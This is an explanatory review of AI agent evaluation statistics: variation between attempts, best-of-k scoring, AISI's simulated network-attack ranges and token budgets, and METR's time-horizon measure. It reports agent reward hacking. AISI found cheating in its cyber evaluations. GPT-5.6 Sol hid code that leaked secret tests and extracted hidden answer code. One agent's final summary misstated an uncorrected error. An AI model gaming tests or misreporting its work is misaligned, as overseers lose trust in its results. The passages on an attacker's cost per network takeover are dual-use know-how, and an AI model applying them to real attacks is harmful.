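Keeping the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score of four models by about 8 points over a single attempt, although some models gained much more than others. The best models completed fewer than 4% of tasks in full. Pass-or-fail results are highly repeatable because the agents nearly always fail, so the variation appears only in the partial scores.

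Long tasks are hard to complete because small risks of error multiply. If an agent passes each check with probability q, independently of the others, it passes all n checks with probability q^n:

| Chance of passing each check | 5 checks | 12 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 7% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 77% | 54% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 61% |

Pass-or-fail results vary most when the chance of success is near 50%. On a task that requires passing every check, an agent that passes 95% of checks has about a 50% chance of success when there are 13 checks, and one that passes 99% has about the same chance when there are 69. A more reliable agent is therefore more repeatable on tasks of moderate length, but its results are just as variable on some longer tasks.

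Independent errors cannot easily explain large swings in partial scores. With 12 equally weighted checks and a 95% chance of passing each, the standard deviation of the score is only 6 points. If all 12 checks also depend on an early decision that the agent gets right 90% of the time, the standard deviation rises to 29 points, because one mistake can reduce the whole score to zero. A shared early decision makes a swing like the Gemini model's, from 0.10 to 0.70 on the same expense task, much easier to explain.

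One SaaS-Bench task shows how an early error spreads. Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a customer record for a company called Arcturus Digital, then attach two invoices, a payment and other entries to it. The form accepted both people and companies. The agent also entered the name of a contact person, Elena Vasquez, and the software created the record for her instead of the company. The agent attached all the later entries to her record. About 50 steps later, it saw the expected balance next to "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" and concluded that everything was correct.

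The agent lost one point out of 33 for the wrong record itself and another nine on four later checks that depended on it. It lost further points for unrelated mistakes and finished with eight. This case shows how errors compound, but it is weaker evidence about variation between attempts. Six of the nine models compared on this task failed to create the company record, which suggests a shared weakness more than bad luck.

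Agents can also fail to fix mistakes they have noticed. In the expense task, Opus 4.6 noticed at step 124 that it had entered a bill with the wrong date and tried to correct it. The date was still wrong at the end, but the agent's final summary gave the correct date. Success may depend on whether the agent checks its corrections, as well as on whether it makes the original mistake.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found large gaps between typical and best results on several other benchmarks. They paired each of four models with each of four harnesses and made four attempts at every task. They also tested two fixed pairings, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. The table compares that agent with the 16 main pairings on the four benchmarks they all attempted.

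| Benchmark | GPT-5.5: average | GPT-5.5: best of four | GPT-5.5: gap | Median gap, 16 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-45: software repair | 65.6% | 86.7% | 21.1 points | 16.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2: command-line work | 60.4% | 76.4% | 16.0 points | 15.6 points |
| VitaBench: multi-turn services | 46.6% | 69.0% | 22.4 points | 28.0 points |
| LOCA-Bench: planning with long inputs | 76.0% | 90.7% | 14.7 points | 13.7 points |

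GPT-5.5 had a higher average than all 16 pairings on software repair and command-line work, but its gaps there were no smaller than the median. The best-of-four figures assume that the best attempt is always chosen. GPT-5.5 is older and weaker than Astra, so the newest models could still be more consistent.

### Length, difficulty or strength

Task length does not predict variation well within the studies, although it is the obvious explanation for the disagreement, since Astra's highly repeatable desktop tasks took about 90 seconds each and SaaS-Bench tasks run to hundreds of steps. One of the fixed pairings that Zhang and colleagues tested, a DeepSeek model in its own harness, used more than 100 times as many tokens per attempt on LOCA-Bench as on VitaBench. Yet its gap between average and best-of-four was smaller on LOCA-Bench, at 17 points compared with 25.

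Bi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the model and cases the same. They also ran Luna in a harness that gave it all the selected evidence in one call and allowed no further steps. About 30% of cases had mixed results, compared with 32–36% in the harnesses where Luna took many steps. The extra steps raised the share of cases solved at least once by 10 or 11 percentage points but hardly changed the amount of variation. However, these investigations were still much shorter than a 400-step office task.

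ShellBench tasks are also short, with a median attempt time of one to three minutes, depending on the harness. Yet Astra had mixed results in 26% of groups of three attempts on ShellBench, compared with 4% of desktop tasks attempted five times each.

Model strength alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Luna and Sol appear in both ShellBench and the study of computer faults, and going from the weaker model to the stronger one had opposite effects:

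| | Average success | Mixed results in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, Luna | 18.8% | about 22% |
| ShellBench, Sol | 61.4% | about 31% |
| Computer faults, Luna | 69% | 32–36% |
| Computer faults, Sol | 84–87% | 7–8% |

On ShellBench, Luna fails most tasks on every attempt, while Sol occasionally succeeds on many of them. On the computer faults, Luna occasionally succeeds on many cases, and Sol solves these reliably. An agent's repeatability depends mostly on how difficult the tasks are for that agent.

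LOCA-Bench allows a test of this with the tasks held fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran 18 agents on its 75 tasks, including the two fixed pairings. Sorting the agents by average success gives:

| Average success | Agents | Average gap to best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 8 | 11 points |
| 25% to 60% | 7 | 23 points |
| Above 70% | 3 | 13 points |

Agents with middling scores gained about twice as much from extra attempts as those with the highest or lowest scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Codex rose from 36% to 71%, while MiniMax M3 in Codex rose only from 87% to 93%. The top group has few agents, but the pattern is expected if variation comes mostly from borderline tasks.

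Relative difficulty doesn't explain all the differences. Astra on the desktop tasks and Sol on the computer faults both averaged about 87%, but only about 7% of Astra's variation was within tasks, compared with about 20% of Sol's. Astra's within-task share was 37% on ShellBench. The judge's inconsistency and the long list of criteria probably explain part of that figure, but desktop tasks may also leave less room for judgment than choosing between conflicting records.

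A better test would repeat the same strong and weak models on short and long tasks of similar difficulty, with automatic grading. *cua-speedrun* has nearly the right materials for this. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of computer tasks, Astra at low effort took about ten times as long per task and averaged 68%, which leaves far more room for variation than the 50 tasks the researchers repeated.

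## Cyber ranges and compute budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

An agent that finishes a task in three attempts out of ten is too unreliable for most users, but it could be good enough for someone attacking a computer network, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Evaluators who study this risk therefore care about an agent's best attempts as well as its typical ones. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 97% chance in ten. Even with a 5% success rate, ten attempts give a 40% chance.

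An attacker can also easily tell which attempt worked, because they can see when they have taken over a network. But on a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then remove the weakness that the next attempt would have used. Attempts at the same network are then no longer independent, and the percentages above are too high.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to take over. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, including the text it reads.

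In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions, by Anthropic's model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer was about to release for anyone to download. They judged it significantly weaker than the leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), but it finished the range once, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* also reports.

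| Model | Completions in ten attempts | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | — |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

The average number of steps completed doesn't show whether a model ever finishes the range, which is what matters most to a determined attacker. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts completed all 32, and the other seven averaged only about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 had almost the same average, but only Kimi K3 ever finished. That difference may be luck, since an agent that finishes 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time.

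AISI's charts show each model's average progress with a shaded band from its worst attempt to its best. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes two extra lines on the May chart that show best attempts, and both lines reach step 32. Best attempts are comparable only between models with the same number of attempts. In April, some models had ten attempts at the full budget and others had five. An agent that finishes 10% of the time has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts but a 41% chance in five.

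The range is also easier than many real targets. It has no active defenders, and agents are not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI does not claim that these models could attack a well-defended network. Some successes may also not be genuine. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it is important to read the record of any attempt that finishes.

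### How little ten attempts settle

The standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts runs from about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from 26% to 88%.

The two Mythos Preview checkpoints together finished 9 of 20 attempts. If the checkpoints were equally good, those nine completions would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts, and the newer checkpoint would get six or more of them 18.5% of the time. The older one would do so equally often, so a difference at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

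The completions alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60% would require about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. Even the difference between three completions for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and none for Opus 4.6 has a p-value of only 0.21, although Mythos Preview also completed more steps on average. Better evidence for the newer checkpoint comes from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it finished in three of ten attempts and the older checkpoint could not finish.

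Ten attempts are more informative about whether an attacker could eventually succeed. Even at a success rate of 7%, the lower end of the interval for three successes in ten attempts, an attacker would need only about 15 attempts on average. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. At that price, a success would cost about $1,300 on average if the success rate were 7%, and $280 if it were 30%. Many attackers could afford either amount, so this conclusion holds despite the large uncertainty about the success rate.

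Cheaper models allow more attempts for the same money, but this only helps if the model has some chance of success. AISI estimates that the same number of tokens costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would buy 71 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 51% chance that at least one succeeded. If the model always got stuck at the same step, they would all fail. V4-Pro made less progress than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, but an average over ten attempts cannot show whether it would succeed occasionally or always get stuck.

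### How the token budget changes the result

A success rate also depends on how long each attempt can run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, however many attempts each model made.

AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, found a similar effect on shorter cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

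Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose attempts with a small budget cost $2 each and succeed 2% of the time, so each success costs $100. With a larger budget, attempts cost $5 and succeed 20% of the time, so each success costs $25. With a still larger budget, attempts cost $12 and succeed 24% of the time, and the cost per success rises to $50 because most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their harder tasks. The budget with the lowest cost per success is best for an attacker who can start again, but a higher budget may still be necessary to find out what the model can do at all.

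### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether these effects extended beyond cyber tasks by giving models much larger budgets than usual. The AISI team tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks, and added earlier AISI results from two cyber benchmarks. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at each task, almost 24,000 attempts in total.

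Every attempt used the same simple harness. When the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier material with a summary written by the model. The agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, either improving its last answer or trying something different. A separate model ended the attempt if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
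|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | some |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | some |
| TerminalBench: command-line work | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software repair | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
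| AISI's shorter cyber tasks | 71 | — | 50 million | — | all 10 |
| The Last Ones | 1 | — | 100 million | — | 3 of 5 |

The extra budget clearly improved scores in mathematics and expert knowledge, but the average gains are imprecise. On FrontierMath, the gain of 11.7 points equals only 1.4 of the 12 tasks, and it varied widely between models. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, the clearest case of extra tokens not helping. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that an agent benefits from more compute when it can search, use tools or check its work, which it had little opportunity to do in these medical conversations.

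The small gains on the two software benchmarks are easier to misread because the usual budgets were already large and the study measured gains from the top of their range. TerminalBench's usual time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, but the study's starting point of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit from extra computing came below the study's starting budget.

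The last column of the table uses a low threshold. To estimate how fast a score was still rising at the limit, the researchers calculated

(score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2),

which gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model's score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61% at 10 million, the rate is 1/0.301, or 3.3 points. The study counts a model as still improving if the rate is at least 1, which requires a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling. On TerminalBench, two late successes in the 430 attempts that a model made under one feedback condition would be enough.

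### Submitting more than one answer

In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the agent received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. In both conditions, an attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
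|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Resubmitting raised scores on all five benchmarks, but the effect of feedback on eventual success was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the gain usually came within three or four submissions, after which agents tended to repeat themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of their gain. On TerminalBench, they reached that point after five submissions with feedback and 14 without it.

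The feedback is more realistic for some tasks than for others. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether they have gained access, but people taking an exam aren't usually told that an answer is wrong and allowed to try again. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because agents could have tried each option in turn. Some of the remaining answers may be short enough to guess, so part of the 25-point gain may come from guessing.

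The gains without feedback also overstate what a real user would get, because the scoring effectively picks out the correct submission afterwards, while a user would have to decide which answer to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

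### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one long attempt or divide them among several shorter ones. Starting again helps when an attempt fails because of an early bad decision. But each attempt has to be long enough to finish the task.

Suppose a task needs at least 3 million tokens, and an attempt with enough tokens succeeds 40% of the time. With a total of 10 million tokens, one long attempt has a 40% chance of success, while three attempts of 3.3 million each have a 78% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts of 1 million each would all fail. The Last Ones shows a similar limit in practice. No model has finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so splitting 100 million tokens equally among more than three attempts would give each a smaller budget than any that has worked.

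McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
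| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short attempts did better on every benchmark at the full budget, but on the last three they did worse until the total was close to that budget. Those tasks require an agent to take many steps with tools, so short attempts often run out of tokens before they can succeed.

These figures assume that someone can identify the successful attempt, as an attacker or a programmer with good tests often can. Short attempts had the largest advantage on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where this is hardest to do. A patient or student asking a new question would have no scoring guide or answer key, so ten different answers could be less useful to them than one.

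### How the budget changes comparisons between models

A small budget can hide much of the progress from one generation of models to the next, because newer models are better at finishing long tasks but don't always finish them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. Tokens per success fell on only four of the six.

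Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. The trend was strongest on TerminalBench, but with only six models, a trend that strong would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The trend is more convincing because it runs in the same direction on all five benchmarks, although they were all run on the same models.

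AISI's estimates of progress on cyber tasks depend heavily on the token budget. AISI estimates the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The direction of this effect is believable, but the 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and AISI wrote that it could not calculate these lengths without the 2.5-million-token limit because success rates were too high.

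Individual tasks give clearer evidence of how budget affects long tasks. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any agent needed to succeed. This minimum grew with human completion time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Any fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, though, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of them.

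### Do benchmarks give models enough work?

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* (June 2026), Joel Becker of METR argued that many benchmarks understate what models can do because they let models do too little work. He considers labour "adequate" when a model continues until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task.

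Becker's main example is RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. He and his colleagues expected the scores of early models such as o1-preview to level off quickly. The score of a single attempt usually did level off with more time, but the best score kept rising with more independent attempts. Becker points out that a harness could get the same gain within one long run by making short attempts in sequence and keeping the best result.

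His other examples show that models had small budgets, but not that larger ones would have helped. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, agents spend at most a few dollars on work that would cost hundreds if a person did it. On PostTrainBench, where agents train a language model, some stopped after two to four of their ten hours. Longer runs scored higher but, as in the flight-delay study, this does not prove that more work would help. The agents that stopped early had time left, so a larger budget alone would not have changed their behaviour.

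Becker's argument is limited because keeping the best attempt requires a way to recognise it. He notes that this works on RE-Bench because agents can usually see their scores as they work, but many tasks have no such score.

A reader replying to the post raised a second objection, that the returns to best-of-k are logarithmic at best and probably worse. Whether this is right depends on the upper tail of the scores. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average the best attempt is expected to be, for a bell curve and for an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail.

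| Number of attempts | Bell curve | Exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 standard deviations to the best score under the exponential distribution, so returns are logarithmic, while under the bell curve each increase adds less than the one before. The scores in the flight-delay study had no long upper tail, so the objection probably holds there. The power law of coverage in the 2024 study also means that each new success takes more and more attempts.

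But Becker's claim is consistent with diminishing returns. The budgets he compares, $3 and $300, are two tenfold increases apart, which could raise a score a lot even if returns are logarithmic. In AISI's study, a tenfold increase in tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath and an average of about 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, but almost nothing on HealthBench. So Becker is probably right about many benchmarks, but an evaluator has to test each one. METR (2026) applies the same distinction to measures of ability. A raw score is enough when extra spending hardly changes it, but otherwise the measure has to account for the compute used.

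## METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

To estimate the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, AISI uses a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length means the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

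### From human times to a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimated its length.

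Each agent then made about eight attempts at every task, and METR marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with continuous scores, it set a threshold based on human performance. Finally, it fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the probability of success and t is the task's length. The two fitted numbers are h, the length at which P is 50%, and β, which controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the curve is a falling S shape. The length at which the agent succeeds with any other probability p is

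h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. This is a quarter of h if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

### The gap between the two horizons

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 11 times shorter. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, which gives the whole curve:

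| Length of task for a person | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The curve is shallow, so the agent still has a fair chance on tasks much longer than its 50% horizon and sometimes fails on very short ones. Kwa and colleagues found a smaller gap in earlier models, whose 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons.

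In January 2026, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
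| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes between the two suites, although the model had not changed. Its 50% horizon ended up almost where it began, because the new tasks raised it by 11% (METR, 2026) and a correction in March lowered it again. The correction removed a penalty in the fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow and so had lowered the 80% horizons.

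The instability may also arise because human time predicts difficulty poorly in this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI agents. If the success rate hardly changes between those lengths, a small change in the data can greatly change an 80% horizon.

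METR's task suite has too few long tasks to measure the longest time horizons reliably. It has no tasks over 30 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR added that warning in May 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

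### Why the curve does not give coverage

The fitted curve doesn't show how much extra attempts would help on tasks of a given length, because a 50% success rate could come from an agent with an even chance on every task, like the hypothetical agent A, or from one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, like agent B.

The reason is in the fitting procedure, which METR (2026) set out in a March post. For each agent, METR chooses h and β to maximise

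sum over tasks of w · [S · log P + (1 − S) · log(1 − P)],

where S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, P is the probability on the curve at that task's length, and w is a weight that reduces the influence of large groups of similar tasks. This expression depends on S only through a simple sum. Two equally weighted tasks of the same length with success rates of 100% and 0% therefore contribute exactly as much as two with success rates of 50%.

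Even an agent with no variation between attempts could produce a smooth curve of success rate against task length. Suppose it solves every task below a certain difficulty and fails every task above it, and that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty only roughly. The share of tasks it solves would then fall gradually as tasks get longer. Its 80% horizon would be the length at which it solves four out of five tasks on every attempt and fails the fifth however often it retries.

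METR's attempt data show that real agents are between two extremes: getting the same result on every attempt at a task, and having a 50% chance of success on every task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% success rate, six attempts would give mixed results on 97% of tasks.

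Coverage near GPT-5's horizon was therefore about two-thirds. It would have been close to 100% if the tasks had been equally difficult and the attempts independent. Assuming six to eight attempts per task, between about a sixth and two-fifths of the total variance was within tasks, depending on how evenly successes and failures were split on tasks with mixed results. The rest was between tasks that take a person about the same time.

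This also limits how much extra attempts can improve the precision of a horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long, the range that contained the 50% horizons of the best models of 2025. Eight attempts at each would give 112 results. If these were independent, the average success rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With as much variation between tasks as GPT-5 showed, the standard error would be 10 to 12 points, and more attempts at the same 14 tasks would barely reduce it. METR's confidence intervals allow for variation between tasks, because METR calculates them by resampling groups of tasks and individual tasks as well as attempts.

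### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The curve also depends on which attempts count as successes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

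METR calculated the 50% horizon under three rules. The last column applies each rule to a hypothetical task that a model attempted six times. The model succeeded honestly twice, failed honestly once and cheated three times.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Success rate on the invented task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 2 of 6, or 33% |
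| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | — | 5 of 6, or 83% |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the value to compare with other models' horizons. It reflects how often the agent completes tasks without cheating, but it can understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if no shortcut had been available.

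Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, they would have gone about as well as the honest ones. But if an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon estimate. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, and no task in the suite is nearly that long.

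If cheating counts as success, the success rate measures how often the agent passes the grader by any means. That may interest someone studying how agents defeat tests, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent could do the work.

The choice of how to count rule-breaking attempts changes the estimate more than twentyfold here, though it hardly mattered to the typical score in the flight-delay study, where few attempts broke the rules. A shallow curve magnifies the effect. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.6's, raising its success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 75% would move its 50% horizon from 11 hours to about 71.

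METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones in software and research. It also notes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### The dispute over the 50% bar

An agent that fails half the time is of little use to someone who can't easily check its work. Adams, in *George Adams's Shortform*, argues that METR should also test for a 99.9% success rate, because a system can be unreliable even when each of its parts nearly always works. He compares this to self-driving cars. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) accepts much of this premise. It says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that a 50% horizon of a given length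 does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks.

METR's main defence is that the data can't support a much higher bar. If an agent makes n independent attempts at tasks close to its horizon for success rate p, the standard error of the logarithm of that horizon is roughly

1 / (β · √(n · p · (1 − p))).

The uncertainty in the estimated horizon is smallest at p = 50%. It is 25% larger at 80% and five times as large at 99%, so matching the precision of the 50% horizon at 99% would take about 25 times as many attempts. Those attempts would also have to be on different tasks, since repeating a few tasks adds little. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, because no agent could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

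Extending the fitted curve can't replace these tasks. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The curve has only two fitted numbers, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately, and results at other task lengths largely determine that figure. Adams suggests testing many very short tasks instead. METR replies that it is harder to design such tasks and to time people doing them, although repeated attempts at short tasks can measure consistency directly, as pass^3 did on ShellBench.

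The claim that the 50% horizon is the best-estimated point is less convincing for the strongest models. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval is 3.9 times the lower end at 50% and 5 times at 80%, which fits the claim. For GPT-5.2, the two ratios are about equal. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is 11 at 50% but only 6 at 80%, because few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate falls below half.

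METR's March post shows how loosely the data constrain the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6. METR changed every failure by the model on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A logistic curve gives near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. This moves the 50% point to longer task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it. The choice of curve still affected the 80% horizon more, with reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6 differing by a factor of about 2, compared with 1.5 at 50%.

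Another argument for a lower success threshold is that people fail too. In the discussion under *Improved visualizations of METR time horizons paper*, a commenter expects a 95% threshold to understate AI progress unless METR also measures experts who have been told to focus on reliability. METR's existing human data isn't enough to test this. Applying the same method to its paid professionals gives a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, but Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move to another task.

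The choice between 50% and 80% has made little difference to the measured rate of progress. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. Errors in the human times also affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of those times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

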